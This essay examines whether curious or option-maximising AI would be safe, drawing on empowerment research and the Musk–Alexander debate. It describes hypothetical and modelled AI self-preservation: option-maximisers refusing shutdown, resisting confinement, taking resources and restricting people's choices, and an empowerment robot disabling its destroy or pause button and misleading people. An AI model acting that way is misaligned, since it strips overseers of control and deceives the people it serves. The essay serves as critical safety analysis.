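Amayuelas and colleagues reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that predict how their surroundings will respond, improve those predictions, choose actions for what they will learn from them, and keep what they have learned after the conversation has dropped out of memory. For open-ended curiosity, they also require an agent to choose its own questions. They conclude that current language-model agents mostly fall short. This is a reasonable standard for engineers, but it doesn't test motive, since a person with severe amnesia can be curious and still keep very little of what they learn.

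One of their proposed tests does bear on motive. Researchers would offer an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task, one more informative than the other, and see which it prefers. They would then switch off the agent's curiosity bonus, an internal reward for learning, and see whether the preference disappears. This would work well for an agent with a separate bonus of this kind, but an ordinary language model has none to switch off. It might also prefer the informative action only because it expects the information to be useful later.

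Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, came closer to observing self-chosen inquiry. He ran six models three times each without a task, but with a memory they could write to and a way to message a human operator. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 started from how ants find food and designed a search algorithm with a "negative pheromone" that marks bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, so it traced the code by hand and found four bugs. In four runs the agent experimented on itself, for example by predicting its next action, which it got wrong. In the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in all three of its runs, while GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all of theirs.

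None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after the session ended. This is weak evidence against a general drive for resources and survival, because the agents had little to gain and, on the instrumental view, an agent without a goal has no reason to acquire the means to achieve one.

The behaviour was self-directed, but the prompt could explain much of it. Szeider told each agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so an obedient model would have looked curious. He thinks the agents' reflections on themselves most plausibly come from their training on human text. Researchers could test whether any of these models prefer inquiry by removing the mentions of exploration from the prompt and offering the models an equally easy alternative.

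## Would an AI that maximises options or curiosity be safe?

Developers could try to build a chosen drive into an AI instead of accepting whichever drives training happens to produce. Some people have argued that the right drive would make even a very powerful AI safe. Wissner-Gross has considered AIs that keep future options open, first for themselves and later for humanity, while Elon Musk hopes that a curious AI would be safe.

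### An AI that maximises its own options

When io9 asked Wissner-Gross in 2013 how friendly a superintelligence based on his account would be, he said nobody had a "universal answer" yet. He suggested looking at finance, where programs already did much of the trading. They competed with one another for scarce resources, and the fastest had become almost indifferent to the human economy, because ordinary business news unfolds too slowly to affect their success. But he didn't think competition was inevitable. The two discs in his string puzzle had worked together, and he expected cooperation to emerge wherever it makes more futures possible than competition does.

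Maximising options is a weak guarantee of safety. Suppose a machine and a town share ten units of electricity, and each unit lets whoever holds it make one extra yes-or-no choice. With all ten units the machine has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible futures, and each unit it leaves to the town halves that number, so a machine that maximises only its own options will take all ten.

Now suppose the townspeople run a power station that can supply the machine with eight more units, but only if they keep four. Cooperation gives the machine 10 − 4 + 8 = 14 units, so it leaves the town only those four. If it later finds that it can spend two units on robots to run the station, it will stop cooperating and take everything, because that gives it 10 − 2 + 8 = 16 units.

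An agent may want other people to have fewer options if they could get in its way, even when it could share what it has without loss, as with a map that can be copied. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. It improved greatly when he added a feature that counted its available moves minus its opponent's. Nobody in his university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves left. The program restricted its opponents in order to win, and Hibbard expects a powerful AI to restrict people's choices for similar reasons, for example by not telling them about some of their options.

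The original formula doesn't protect the town, even though it covers the whole system and so could count the town's futures as well as the machine's. There are 1,024 joint futures however the machine divides the ten units, so the formula gives the machine no reason to leave the townspeople any power.

Wissner-Gross also told io9 that AIs may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning confined so that they can't affect the outside world. In an early version of the balancing experiment, the software controlled an agent on a pogo stick and found a pattern of bounces that broke the simulation. He compared this to an AI breaking out of its box. The incident is better evidence that such programs exploit bugs than that they try to escape, since nothing suggests this one had a model of anything outside the simulation.

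Still, his prediction follows from the objective if the AI's model of the world includes anything outside its confines and it plans far enough ahead to get there. The same reasoning applies to an off switch. Being switched off would end the AI's future options, so an agent that only maximises those options never has a reason to allow it.

### Musk's case for a curious AI

Musk launched xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in July 2023. He vowed that it would seek to "understand the universe", as McBride and Metz reported in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (2023). He argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be on humanity's side because a universe with people is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He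 also worried that an AI trained to be good could easily become the opposite.

Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm. An AI that found people interesting might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and then study simulations, which could teach it about humanity more efficiently than leaving society intact. After a thousand years it might decide that sentient lizard-people would be more interesting than humans.

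Existing curiosity bonuses give some support to these worries. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no further reward from whatever it has already understood. Alexander also imagines an AI that equates being interesting with being complex and replaces people with random noise, which is the noisy-TV problem on a larger scale.

Musk gave a fuller defence in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that an AI whose mission was to understand the universe would want intelligence to spread, because nobody can understand the universe without existing, and would also want to see what becomes of humanity. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have created protected areas for them. When Patel suggested that an AI might turn Earth into something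 more interesting than people, Musk said that eliminating humanity would yield only a few more robots, all much the same, and lose all the information about how humanity might develop.

That last point is the best argument for the plan because it rests on a comparison of what the AI would gain and what it would lose. Earth has only about 0.2% of the total mass of the Sun's planets. An AI that could use all of them would gain very little by taking Earth apart, and it would destroy the only life it knew of. The argument is weaker for an AI that is just starting out and has only Earth's materials. It also supports only keeping some people alive, which is much less than keeping them free or happy, or giving them a say in what happens outside the place where they are kept.

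The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that people may be more interesting than rocks without being more interesting than everything an AI could put in their place. If identical robots are dull, the AI can make each one different. He also notes that understanding the universe isn't the same as watching interesting things happen in it. If an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the question would be easiest to answer if humanity went nowhere.

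### Training an AI to be curious

Alexander also doubts that developers can reliably make an AI curious in the first place. Suppose they reward an AI whenever it seems curious, and it uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It has passed every test, but it may have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, the easiest way to be certain of their positions would be to empty the solar system.

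Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Grok, which xAI had told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked Jews on the social network X, and Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had to remove most of the more offensive posts. The episode shows that an instruction can have effects its author didn't intend. It is weaker evidence about how a curious AI would behave, since nothing indicates that Grok was curious.

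Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then say "Stop!" if it began vivisecting people, whereas an AI that cared only about curiosity would carry on. Musk said in the interview that people won't be able to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, so the best they can do is try to give it good values. If he is right, Alexander's AI might not stop either. But Musk's plan would then be even riskier, because its designers would have to define curiosity correctly before they lost the ability to change it. Musk said he was talking about probabilities, not certainties.

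### An AI that gives people more options

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Researchers have used it to design machines that keep options open for people instead of for themselves. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed an assistant that increases a person's control over their surroundings, so it doesn't have to guess what the person wants.

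Their method worked only in simple settings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used neural networks to estimate how much a person's actions influence later events, given how that person actually behaves. They paired the resulting assistant with a program that imitated human players in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together. The table shows the average scores.

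| Kitchen | Assistant of Myers and colleagues | Assistant that infers the goal | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant won in all three kitchens, but neither rival clearly beat an assistant that moved at random. In one game, the new assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. A second pot was nearly full, but filling it would have done less to increase the effect of its partner's action.

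Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, raising a person's empowerment raises the minimum reward the person can expect on average. The proof assumes that the person's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that the person could eventually reach any of them. Real people care far more about some outcomes than others, and they can't reverse some of their choices. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The couple will have fewer options for holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them.

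*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the approach to coding assistants, whose suggestions often start out helpful but then implement the wrong functions. The method trains an assistant, without feedback from programmers, to make it easier for them to complete more tasks.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that empowers its user can leave other people worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 cells with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They checked whether the bystander had less influence over the next three steps with these assistants than with one that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated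 layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses influence: empowerment objective | Bystander loses influence: goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the cell the bystander was trying to reach. In others the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because moving the box wouldn't help the user. Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss of influence, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence but not how much they lost.

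The empowerment objective does better in the last row. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze it. This protection came from how the researchers calculated the user's empowerment, as the objective gave no weight to the bystander.

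The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tested this in a smaller trial, using 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But it significantly reduced how often the user reached its goals.

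### Dividing options among people

Maximising the sum of people's options can also produce a very unequal result. Suppose an AI divides the ten units of electricity between two people, and each unit again doubles its holder's number of options. A person with m units then has 2ᵐ options, or m *bits* of power.

| Units for each person | Total options | Total bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 64 | 10 | 0.06 |
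| 8 and 2 | 260 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 10 and 0 | 1,025 | 10 | 1.00 |

An AI that maximised total options would give all the electricity to one person, and one that maximised total bits would have no preference about how to divide it. The penalty in the last column comes from Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). It takes one divided by each person's number of options and adds up the results. An AI that minimised this penalty would split the electricity equally.

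Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by the goals that the person could achieve. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability of success and square it, then add up the squares. Someone who can choose either of two certain outcomes scores 2. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, each outcome can be reached with probability ½, so the score is 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as for a single certain outcome. Unlike causal path entropy, their measure therefore doesn't reward randomness.

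They tested the idea on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from the cell the person wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which cell that was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

Their second paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the penalty from a list of conditions and lets designers choose how strongly it protects the people with the least power. The general form is

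penalty = Σ 2^(−ξW)

where W is each person's power in bits and ξ sets the strength of the protection. The table uses ξ = 1, which protects individuals less than it may seem to. Suppose three people have two options each, for a penalty of 1.5. If the AI takes away one person's only choice and gives the other two people five options each, the penalty falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the AI would do it.

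Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k other people, each starting with two options, cannot make up for such a loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. But with ξ that high, the AI would ignore almost everyone except those with the fewest options.

Their robot behaves well in some situations. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Under the formula, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the robot asks once and then obeys.

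The robot also behaves in ways that should worry anyone who hopes human empowerment will guarantee human control. If it has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. If it considers its help valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs would help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham point out these problems themselves and call for independent attempts to find more.

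### Which options, and for how long?

An AI that maximises a person's options can respond differently to the same request depending on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a climber asks for help to reach a dangerous summit. An AI with a short horizon will help, because that adds the summit to the places the climber can go. An AI with a long horizon may refuse, because a fall would end all the climber's later options. Neither AI takes into account how much the climber wants to reach the summit.

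Designers also have to decide what counts as a separate option. A choice among 1,024 shades of paint amounts to ten bits, while a choice between two cities to live in amounts to one. An AI that counted each shade as a separate option would raise a person's score far more by offering the paint than by offering the cities. Designers could group the shades together, but only by judging that the differences between them hardly matter to people.

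Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals people are likely to have and gives those goals more weight. That would help with the paint and perhaps with the climber. But the AI would again have to work out what people want, which Du and colleagues hoped to avoid.
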